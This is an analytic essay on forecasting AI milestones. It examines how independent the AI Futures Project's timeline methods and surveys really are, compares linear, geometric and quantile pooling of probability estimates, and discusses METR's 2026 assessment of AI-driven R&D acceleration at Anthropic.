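The 2022 tournament offers the most direct test of whether short-range accuracy should change anyone's long-range view. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. We therefore can't use the short-range scores to choose between the long-range estimates. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, but nobody yet knows whose long-range estimates are right. Most of the 38 questions also had little to do with AI.

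AI Digest's survey bears more directly on timelines, and the result was much the same. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not significant. The AI Futures Project noted that since the respondents were about right on benchmarks, their median date would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. That caveat matters because respondents with later dates could use their own scores to support those dates.

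Epoch's explanation is that two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about what the scores mean, as Lifland and Ege Erdil do. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. Benchmark questions can't show whether he or Lifland is right, however many are asked. A useful question is one they would answer differently, such as whether AI companies will stop hiring programmers.

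Even a good record on closely related questions may not last a year. Cotra finished third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she considered this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But METR reported 27 hours in November, so her original forecast may have been about right, if the new tasks are comparable with the old ones.

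A question from the 2022 tournament that resolves in 2030 will separate the groups better, but only if the answer is yes. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one.

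## Finding out how independent the routes are

A forecaster whose predicted date is still years away can at least check whether other methods give the same date. When Kokotajlo did this in August 2026, he was struck that all three anchors in the AI Futures Model "gave basically the same answer, independently", with the Automated Coder (AC) arriving around the end of 2027. He also saw an "interesting convergence" with the date from grading *AI 2027*. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he made his forecast slightly more confident because the three anchors agreed. Whether the agreement justifies this depends on how likely the estimates are to all be wrong for the same reason.

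### How close the dates were

Kokotajlo took both of the scenario's dates, mid-2027 at a 75% pace and early 2028 at a 60% pace, as agreeing with the model's median of about December 2027. But paces from 60% to 90% give dates spanning a full year, so there was little chance of a mismatch. Counted from August 2026, the simple uplift calculation with his own medians gives a wait of 21 months, while the scenario at a 75% pace gives 12.

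Even so, the dates are closer together than independent methods would usually produce. Kokotajlo's 80% range for AC covers 39 months, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 months if the distribution is roughly normal. Two independent estimates with errors of that size would differ by 17 months on average. Unless the agreement is luck, the methods are either more accurate than he thinks or share most of their errors.

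Agreement alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Four estimates can fall within a month or two of each other and still all be about a year out, because they share an error.

### The effective number of estimates

A standard formula converts *n* correlated estimates into the number of independent ones that would be equally informative:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between the errors of each pair of estimates. Four estimates count as four independent ones if *r* is 0 and as only one if *r* is 1.

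To see where the formula comes from, suppose each estimate's error has two parts, one that all the estimates share and one of its own. The correlation is then the shared variance divided by the total variance. Averaging four estimates halves the typical size of the separate part but doesn't reduce the shared part.

| | Mostly shared error | Mostly separate error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | 12 months | 6 months |
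| Separate part | 6 months | 12 months |
| Correlation, *r* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Typical error of one estimate | 13.4 months | 13.4 months |
| Typical error of the average of four | 12.4 months | 8.5 months |
| Effective number for four estimates | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Most that any number of estimates can be worth | 1.25 | 5 |

With *r* at 0.8, three extra methods reduce the typical error by only one month. The last row is 1 ÷ *r*, the limit as the number of estimates grows.

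Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. They found that the upper limits on the precision of dependent sources tend to be "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a later paper, restates their result for experts who are all equally correlated. It concludes that consulting many of them often isn't worthwhile, because each extra expert soon adds almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler worked mainly with normally distributed errors, so their result is only approximate for AI timelines, which have a long right tail.

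### The inputs they share

Nobody has measured *r* for AI timelines, but a forecaster can get a rough idea by listing what the routes have in common.

| Input | Scenario grading | AI Futures Model | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | One of the graded indicators | An anchor | The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts it |
| AI company revenue | One of the graded indicators | An anchor | AI Digest's respondents forecast it |
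| Uplift | Graded against the team's own estimate | An anchor, starting from the forecaster's own estimate | AI Digest's 2026 survey asks about it |
| Computing power | Seven of 15 predictions in February | Projected growth affects the date under every anchor | Respondents may take it into account |

A single judgement can therefore shift the results of two routes in the same direction. A lower estimate of present uplift reduces the scenario's score and delays AC in the model. Lowering the estimate from 2 to 1.5, for example, adds one doubling (five months) to Kokotajlo's hand calculation.

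The three anchors share not only data but also the rest of the model, which determines when AI reaches the required level. At the August rate of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a 16-month wait means AI needs another 20 points. If growth slowed to 12 points a year, those 20 points would take 20 months. AC would move from December 2027 to April 2028 under all three anchors, so they would still agree exactly.

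Such an error is quite possible. The AI Futures Project had not updated its projections of computing power and other inputs since December 2025, and Halstead had since come to expect more investment in AI than those projections included. Lifland pointed out that the model treats progress in training data as proportional to progress in algorithms, and thought modelling data properly would probably delay AC a little. Either correction would move all three dates in the same direction.

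The group has already made the same mistake in two models. Both of Lifland's models for *AI 2027* assumed a much larger early speedup from AI than the rebuilt model does. Both models' dates were years too early by the rebuilt model's standard, but comparing them with each other could not have shown this.

### The people they share

Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three anchors. He says he guessed the values without doing the calculation in his head, and the team then worked out the dates. This makes deliberate matching unlikely. But someone who thinks coding agents are improving quickly may well choose a high present uplift, a short doubling time and a low required time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 led Kokotajlo to shorten the required horizon in the spring, and it could easily have raised his estimate of uplift too.

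The authors acknowledge the danger in a footnote: "It's possible we were subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift values.

The scenario's dates followed Kokotajlo's early median, so it isn't a separate opinion either. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo then thought, roughly, that AI was already very good at most things except tasks with many steps, and mainly needed training on those. METR's time horizon measures progress on that kind of task, so the scenario and the time-horizon anchor both depend on the belief that long tasks are the main obstacle.

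Halstead thinks alignment and sound judgement could turn out to be the obstacle to AC if they can't improve as quickly as technical skill. The uplift trend might then slow, but revenue and time horizons could keep rising for a while, so all three anchors could give too early a date for AC.

The three forecasters disagree even though they used the same model. Replacing the forecaster moved the August median for AC by up to 26 months, while replacing Kokotajlo's anchor barely moved it. Some of the 26 months comes from personal adjustments the forecasters made after running the model.

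Winkler and Clemen (2004) found something similar in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, where they asked people to estimate how strongly pairs of quantities were correlated. They averaged the answers from several methods, several people or both, and adding people generally improved accuracy much more than adding methods did. Correlation estimates are far easier to check than AI timelines, but the result is a reason to prefer three forecasters with one method each to one forecaster with three methods.

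### Surveys and outside models

Anyone answering a survey about AI since the spring of 2025 may have read *AI 2027* or seen METR's chart. AI Digest's survey has especially close ties to the scenario. The AI Futures Project, AI Digest and Epoch AI wrote the analysis of its results together and described the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Lifland then promoted the 2026 survey on the AI Futures Project's blog. The survey asks about benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, which the AI Futures Project also uses to grade its scenario.

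The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is further removed from the team, but it forecasts METR's time horizon, so its members have probably looked at the chart. Even a forecaster with a long record of her own may depend on it. Cotra, who now works at METR, started her January forecast from METR's long-run trend, which implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours, and raised her estimate because progress might have sped up.

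The October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was conducted before either source existed, so neither can have influenced its respondents. Their answers are the most independent of the team's work, but also the most out of date. Their 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so it neither confirms nor contradicts a date of 2027 for AC. The estimates whose close agreement impressed Kokotajlo therefore all came from his own team.

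Outside models can also be less independent than they look. Kwa's eight-parameter model has a different author from the AI Futures Model, but METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) calls it "a simplified version" of that model. Kwa's model therefore can't show whether the approach the two share, in which AI gradually automates its own research, is right.

### Which differences are real

The routes still differ in four ways that could produce separate errors.

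The clearest difference in authorship is between the surveys and the other routes. Thousands of researchers answered the survey by Grace and colleagues, and most of the panel's members have no connection with the AI Futures Project.

The routes also use some different data. Grading the scenario's prose covers security, the top company's lead and the behaviour of governments, none of which the model uses to predict the date of AC. Survey respondents can draw on unpublished experience from their own laboratories.

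The methods also cover different periods. The scenario's grade covers the months since April 2025, METR's trend goes back to 2019, and Anthropic's surveys of uplift cover only seven months. A temporary burst of progress would therefore distort the uplift trend much more than the long-run time-horizon trend. The AI Futures Project lost some of the long-run trend's protection against such bursts when it gave more weight to the recent, faster time-horizon trend.

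Finally, each route can fail in its own way. For example, the time between events in the scenario can be wrong, and the wording of a survey's questions can skew the answers.

A rough calculation shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose the three anchors have correlations of 0.9 with one another and 0.5 with the scenario. The average over the six pairs is 0.7, so the four estimates are equivalent to 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3, independent ones. Adding a survey that has a correlation of 0.2 with each of them lowers the average over the ten pairs to 0.5 and raises the effective number to 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. The survey therefore adds about 0.4, compared with about 0.3 for the team's second, third and fourth estimates together.

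These correlations are guesses, and the survey would first have to ask about AC. But if they are roughly right, the agreement Kokotajlo found is only slightly stronger evidence than a single estimate. He made suitably small changes in response, narrowing his forecast slightly and shifting the scenario by one month.

### Testing for independence

The most informative test is to give the same question to separate teams. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters expected. Both groups were working on the same forecast, so a team that wrote its own scenario and built its own model might differ even more.

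Another safeguard is to fix the parameters before anyone sees the dates. The forecasters could give their values to a colleague, who would record them and run the model only once they were final. This works less well for simple models, because an experienced forecaster can work out in their head that about four doublings of five months each take less than two years. The safeguard would work better if different people supplied the present uplift, its doubling time and the level required for AC.

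The team could also estimate part of *r* directly. In each simulation it would draw one set of values for the shared inputs, such as growth in computing power, and separate values for each anchor, then record all three dates. The correlation between the dates over thousands of runs would be a useful minimum for *r*, but probably too low, because every run uses the same equations and so leaves out any error in them.

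Removing shared indicators delays the scenario's forecast more. Suppose a grader takes the February scores and drops time horizon, revenue and uplift because the model already uses them. The remaining scores are roughly 0.37 for benchmarks, 0.44 for valuation and 0.9 for computing power. Their mean is 0.57, which puts AC in April 2028 instead of December 2027. The model also uses computing power, and dropping that too lowers the mean to about 0.4 and moves AC to the summer of 2029.

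I wouldn't take the 2029 date seriously, since it depends on only two benchmarks and one company's valuation. But the exercise shows that little of the scenario's numerical grade is independent of the model. A better design would assign each indicator to one route in advance, for example by using time horizon only in the model and revenue only in the grading.

New evidence can also test independence, because estimates with separate errors shouldn't all miss in the same direction. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speedup that large. If METR is right, all three forecasters underestimated the speedup, even though they used different parameters.

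After the METR report, Lifland and colleagues presented several new simple methods for estimating when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic and its staff. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many other people revised their timelines in response to the same report. Their new dates don't independently confirm it.

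A second measurement of uplift from another source would help more. Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) uses a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, compared with the 7 times he had previously assumed for Anthropic. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. But if uplift is much closer to 1.3 than to 7, then the uplift anchor, the scenario's uplift score and several of the November methods are all too optimistic.

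## Combining the estimates into one probability distribution

Because the methods share much evidence, combining them adds less certainty than combining the same number of independent estimates would. A forecaster who still needs a single probability can follow these steps.

1. Choose one milestone and one condition, such as development running as fast as is technically feasible.
2. Translate every estimate to that milestone and condition.
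3. Add a spread to any estimate that is only a date.
4. Decide how much weight each estimate deserves.
5. Pool the estimates.
6. Adjust the result for whatever all of them leave out.

Estimates need to refer to the same event before they are averaged, because the average of two estimates about different events describes neither event. It is safer to make adjustments after averaging, because a forecaster who adjusts each estimate first can easily make the same adjustment again afterwards.

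### Translating the estimates

The AI Futures Model is built around the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, which neither the surveys by Grace and colleagues nor the panel's AGI question covered. The panel came closest to covering AC in its fourth wave, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect AI research and development.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a better common milestone, because both it and the panel's AGI cover nearly all mental work. Some of the remaining differences between the definitions would make TED-AI arrive earlier than the panel's AGI, and others would make it arrive later.

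| Difference | TED-AI compared with the panel's AGI |
|---|---|
| TED-AI must match top experts, while AGI must beat a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks | Later |
| AGI must be on sale | Earlier |
| AGI may cost at most five times as much as human labour | Earlier |
| More than half of the panel must agree that AGI exists | Earlier |

Nobody has measured these effects, so it isn't clear which event would come first. Anyone who uses the panel's AGI date for TED-AI is guessing that the effects roughly cancel out.

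Another difference is that only the panel's forecasts allow for a slowdown. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, a 50% forecast that assumes feasible speed becomes 35% for the real world, and a 3% panel forecast becomes 4.3% (3 ÷ 0.7) at feasible speed. Most of the gap remains after either conversion, so the two routes must disagree mainly for other reasons.

Within one route, a forecaster can get from AC to TED-AI by multiplying the chance that AC arrives in each period by the chance that TED-AI then follows before a given date, and adding the results. Suppose AC has a 10% chance of arriving before 2027 and a 20% chance in each half of 2027, and the chances of TED-AI following before 2028 are 70%, 40% and 10%, respectively. The overall chance of TED-AI before 2028 is then 7% + 8% + 2%, or 17%. Adding a typical delay to the median date for AC would put TED-AI in 2028 or later and leave out that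 17% chance. The AI Futures Model does the calculation separately in every simulation, which also preserves the link between an early AC and a fast takeoff.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 forecasts, from Kokotajlo's to Erdil's, of when AI will have automated most cognitive labour. The ranges around the medians are approximate, and anyone making such a chart has to judge how each forecaster's own milestone relates to the shared one.

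### Giving the scenario's date a spread

*AI 2027* doesn't give a date for TED-AI, which belongs somewhere between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. If progress runs at 0.75 times the scenario's pace, the midpoint between those two milestones is August 2028. Using only this date would assign zero probability to TED-AI arriving before 2028.

As with AC, the range of published pace scores is too narrow to use as the spread of the distribution. The AI Futures Project's February averages would put TED-AI between April 2028 and August 2029. A better guide to the spread is how far forecasts move when news arrives. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AC by more than a year after only three months, so a range of a few months either way would have been far too narrow.

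His August forecast suggests a convenient shape. His 10%, 50% and 90% dates for AC were about 5, 15 and 44 months away, each roughly three times as far off as the one before. A lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical in ratios instead of months, fits this well:

chance by a date = Φ(ln(months to the date ÷ median months) ÷ *s*)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the 10% and 90% dates are a factor of three from the median, *s* is ln(3) ÷ 1.28, or 0.86. In August 2026 the scenario's date for TED-AI was about 24 months away and the end of 2027 was 16.5 months away, which gives a 33% chance of TED-AI before 2028. With a factor of 1.5, the chance would be 12%. The choice of spread therefore affects the result as much as anything in the grading.

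### Three ways to pool

Linear pooling averages the probabilities. With weight *w* on the first estimate,

pooled probability = *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂

Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, works with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

pooled odds = odds₁^*w* × odds₂^(1 − *w*)

To average quantiles, the forecaster averages the dates at which the distributions reach 10%, then does the same for 50%, 90% and so on. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) describes linear pooling as vertical and quantile averaging as horizontal. On a graph of cumulative probability against time, linear pooling averages the heights of the curves at each date, while quantile averaging averages their horizontal positions at each probability.

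Suppose a model gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and a survey gives it 3%, with both translated to the same milestone and condition. The 50% is the middle of the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November, which reflects their own judgement as well as the model. The survey panel published no figure for 2028. Spreading its overall 20% chance of AGI by 2039 evenly over time would give just under 3%, though panelists may have put less of that probability in the earliest years.

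With equal weights, linear pooling gives (50% + 3%) ÷ 2, or 26.5%. For geometric pooling, the odds are 1 and 3/97:

pooled odds = √(1 × 3/97) ≈ 0.176

pooled probability = 0.176 ÷ 1.176 ≈ 15%

Quantile averaging needs complete distributions. The next table extends both forecasts with invented figures for later years, keeping the survey's close to the panel's.

| TED-AI before | Model | Survey | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
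|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 3% | 26.5% | 15% |
| 2030 | 75% | 6% | 40.5% | 30% |
| 2035 | 90% | 13% | 51.5% | 54% |
| 2040 | 95% | 21% | 58% | 69% |
| 2050 | 97% | 40% | 68.5% | 82% |

The linear and geometric pools both reach 50% in 2034. They agree because, with two equally weighted estimates, both pools exceed 50% exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world*. A reader who sees only the pooled median therefore can't tell which rule the forecaster used, even though the chance before 2028 is nearly twice as high under one rule as under the other.

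Averaging the medians gives a very different answer. The model's median is the end of 2027 and the panel's overall median is around 2057, so their average is about 2042, in a decade when the model gives AGI only a 2% chance of arriving. This method also can't produce a combined 90% date, because the panel gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and so has no 90% date to average.

Quantile averaging works better than linear pooling when forecasters agree on the general shape of the distribution and differ modestly about timing. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares the methods on two bell curves, centred on 1 and 3 with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5. Linear pooling leaves two separate peaks, while quantile averaging produces a single bell curve between them. With equal weights, both results have a mean of 2, but the standard deviation is 1.08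 for the linear pool and 0.375 for the quantile average. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) shows that, in general, the two methods give the same mean and the quantile average is never more spread out. *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that a linear pool can be poorly calibrated even if every forecast in it is well calibrated. This is a reason not to use linear pooling by default, but quantile averaging is hardly better when it produces a narrow distribution centred on a date that neither side believes in.

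### What the gap between 26.5% and 15% means

The two rules respond differently to very low probabilities. If the survey's figure fell from 3% to 0.01%, the linear pool would drop only to 25%, while the geometric pool would drop to 1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this as an advantage of geometric pooling, because it takes experts seriously when they give an outcome a low probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a similar example, in which geometric pooling combines 0.1% and 50% into about 3%.

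The right pooling rule depends on why the estimates differ. Tammet and colleagues show that linear pooling is correct when exactly one of several cases holds and each estimate applies to one of them. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of "yes" is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the same rule when someone has no idea which of two experts to trust. If one expert says 1% and the other 10%, linear pooling gives 5.5% and geometric pooling gives 3.2%.

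Geometric pooling is exact in other situations. For example, it is exact when both sources are based on the same evidence and give the same estimate, so their agreement shouldn't make the result more extreme. It is also exact when each source reports log-odds twice as large as its own independent evidence justifies.

A third rule, multiplying the odds, suits two sources with separate evidence and a shared starting probability. If two such sources start from 50% and both arrive at 80%, together they should give 94%. For AI timelines, the result depends heavily on the starting probability. Combining 50% and 3% this way gives 3% if both sources started from 50%, 22% if they started from 10%, and 75% if they started from 1%. The last result is higher than either estimate because both sources found evidence that TED-AI is coming sooner. The routes also share too much evidence for this rule to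 suit them.

Linear pooling seems the better fit for the model and the survey. Their estimates differ mainly over whether AI will soon automate its own development, and one is probably much closer to the truth. The pooled 26.5% reflects our uncertainty about whether the 50% or the 3% is right. The 15% is better suited to two well-informed forecasters who have each considered all the evidence and differ only in degree.

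The difference between the linear and geometric results can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent if TED-AI arrived before 2028. It is worth taking if the probability of arrival by then is above 20%, which is true only of the linear result.

Some evidence favors geometric pooling. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites two empirical studies in which it did very well. On about 850 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, geometric pooling had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for linear pooling, when recent forecasts counted for more. Without that extra weight, the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so weighting recent forecasts more heavily made a bigger difference than the choice of pooling rule. Nobody has a comparable record for AI milestones, and most Metaculus questions don't involve two camps with such different views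 of the world.

The illustrative case is just as sensitive to the weights.

| Weight on the model | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 8% |
| 50% | 26.5% | 15% |
| 70% | 36% | 26% |

A geometric pool that favours the model gives almost the same answer as a linear pool that doesn't, so forecasters should publish the original estimates and the weights along with the result. They should also state which outcomes they distinguished, because this affects geometric pooling. If the question has three possible answers (before 2028, from 2028 to 2049, and later or never) instead of two, geometric pooling of the figures in the table gives 18% for the earliest period instead of 15%, while linear pooling gives 26.5% either way.

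### What the AI Futures authors did in August 2026

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each author gave personal weights to the model's three anchors (uplift, revenue and time horizon) and mixed the resulting distributions. This method, called linear pooling, suits the problem because the anchors are alternative ways of estimating the same unknown, the effective compute that AC requires. Uplift got the most weight, partly because its growth looks closer to a steady exponential than growth in time horizon does.

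Mixing three identical distributions gives the same distribution, even if they were estimated independently, so agreement between estimates can't make their mixture narrower than they are. Kokotajlo therefore had to narrow his forecast by hand to reflect the agreement between the anchors. Moving the AC date one month earlier because of the scenario's grade amounts to taking a weighted average of dates, which is reasonable for two estimates only four months apart.

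Lifland again made his forecast later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered errors, but he adjusted it less than in April 2025 because the new model had been tested much more. He adjusted in the other direction for the period after AC because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

Halstead lowered the probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One way to read these cuts is as a linear pool with a pessimistic alternative. A 14% weight on the possibility that something unknown delays AC past January 2030 turns 70% into 60%, and a weight of about 11% on a delay past January 2035 turns 90% into 80%.

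He then adjusted the takeoff from AC to TED-AI. For each simulation he drew a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no limit, since AI that improves chip production should make very long takeoffs unlikely. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, because some steps in real research can't happen in parallel. Finally, he reweighted the simulations so that their AC dates matched his own forecast. His doubts about AC therefore also affected the TED-AI dates, while the relationship between the two was preserved.

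A real-world probability still has to account for the chance of a slowdown at the end, but only in estimates that don't already include it. In the illustrative case, the chance of a slowdown is 30% and the survey figure already allows for one, so the estimates to pool are 35% and 3%. Linear pooling gives 19%, and geometric pooling gives 11%.

### Reporting two camps separately

The authors never merged their three forecasts into one. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found this odd, asked whether Kokotajlo and Lifland were failing to persuade each other, and said there seemed little point in studying the forecasts if the two couldn't agree. In the forum discussion, another reader noted that their dates for TED-AI had not drawn closer together. Lifland replied that a difference matters if it changes what people should do. Medians of one day and ten days differ by a factor of ten but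 call for nearly the same actions. He was still somewhat concerned that the gap between him and Kokotajlo wasn't shrinking.

A commenter on the same forum preferred that forecasters keep their separate views unless one of them built up a clearly better record. That seems right when they disagree about how the world works. Almost nobody holds the pooled 26.5%, which seems far too low to people who expect AI to automate its own research soon and far too high to people who expect decades of ordinary progress.

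A single number can also lead to bad plans. Suppose a government can either prepare fully for TED-AI before 2028 or invest in slower measures that bring benefits in the 2040s. A pooled median of 2034 might lead it to prepare for the mid-2030s, which neither camp considers the most likely time. If it saw both distributions, it could look for measures that help in either case, or put some money into each. But if it has to make one yes-or-no choice, it needs a probability. If it doesn't pool the distributions explicitly, it will still weight them, but without stating the weights.

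### Using one route to question another

Disagreement between estimates is sometimes more useful than their average. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar entered forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into a model that Epoch AI released in 2023. The model estimates when transformative AI will arrive, and its inputs include growth in spending and progress in algorithms. The tournament's superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. They also expected slower progress in algorithms than Epoch did.

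Even with these cautious inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. With the experts' inputs, it gave 65%. But participants' direct forecasts in the tournament were much lower, at 3.75% for superforecasters and 16% for experts.

Averaging the superforecasters' two figures would give 28% but wouldn't explain why they contradict each other. Hadshar replaced only some of Epoch's inputs, so the superforecasters may have rejected other parts of the model. The direct question also defined transformative AI by its effect, a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, and a participant could expect very capable AI without expecting that much growth. Or the superforecasters may never have compared their two answers. A forecaster who believes the first explanation should examine the model's estimate of the computation required, and one who believes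 the second should change the milestone. If the third is right, the direct answers deserve less weight.

One method should override another only when it exposes something false or impossible in the other. For example, titotal ran the *AI 2027* model backwards and found a bug that made the model predict the superhuman coder nine months too early. Fixing the bug removed the whole error, whereas averaging that date equally with a sound one would have kept four and a half months of it.

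Surveys can be checked in the same way. For example, the panel's time-horizon forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. A forecaster who sees no reason for such a slowdown should ask whether the panel's date for AGI depends on the same expectation, and give that date less weight if it does.

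## Revising the estimate when new evidence arrives: November 2026

The model's 50% in the pooling example is the middle of a range that Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates are the earliest in the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The biggest reason was an assessment that METR published on 5 November.

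### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to, and whether AI is the reason. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try those models itself.

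METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared AECI growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Comparison | Recent speed ÷ earlier speed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

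METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its models may show the trend more cleanly.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A one-time jump implies very different dates from a lasting increase in the rate, which would keep adding to ability.

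In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points well. dprkay suspects that progress has reached twice the old rate only recently and was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

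Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that Anthropic invited METR in while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares has some reason to appear to be progressing quickly, but Anthropic's chief executive was also urging the industry to slow down.

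### From 2 to 1.7

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the *current* acceleration, and that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7.

There are two obvious ways to take 80% of a doubling. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives

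1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

and taking 80% of it on a logarithmic scale gives

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The published 1.7 matches the logarithmic version, which is the natural choice if the effects of separate causes multiply. In that version, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.74 and everything else by a factor of 1.15, for a combined factor of 2.

The difference between 1.74 and 1.8 is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's two inputs. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.4, and the estimate for all developers becomes 1.3. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its factor would be 1.4.

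### What 1.7 implies about researchers

An overall acceleration of 1.7 requires AI to make researchers far more than 1.7 times as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards through two steps. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

AI improves because researchers find better algorithms and because companies train on more computing power, and AI has not sped up the growth in computing power. If each source contributes half of normal progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of that increase, so tripling its rate takes nine times the labour.

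algorithm speed = √(labour speed)

overall speed = (1 + algorithm speed) ÷ 2

| Labour speed | Algorithm speed | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra estimates that labour must have sped up by a factor of four to nine, allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it. She then raises this to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. This is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff were reporting by October.

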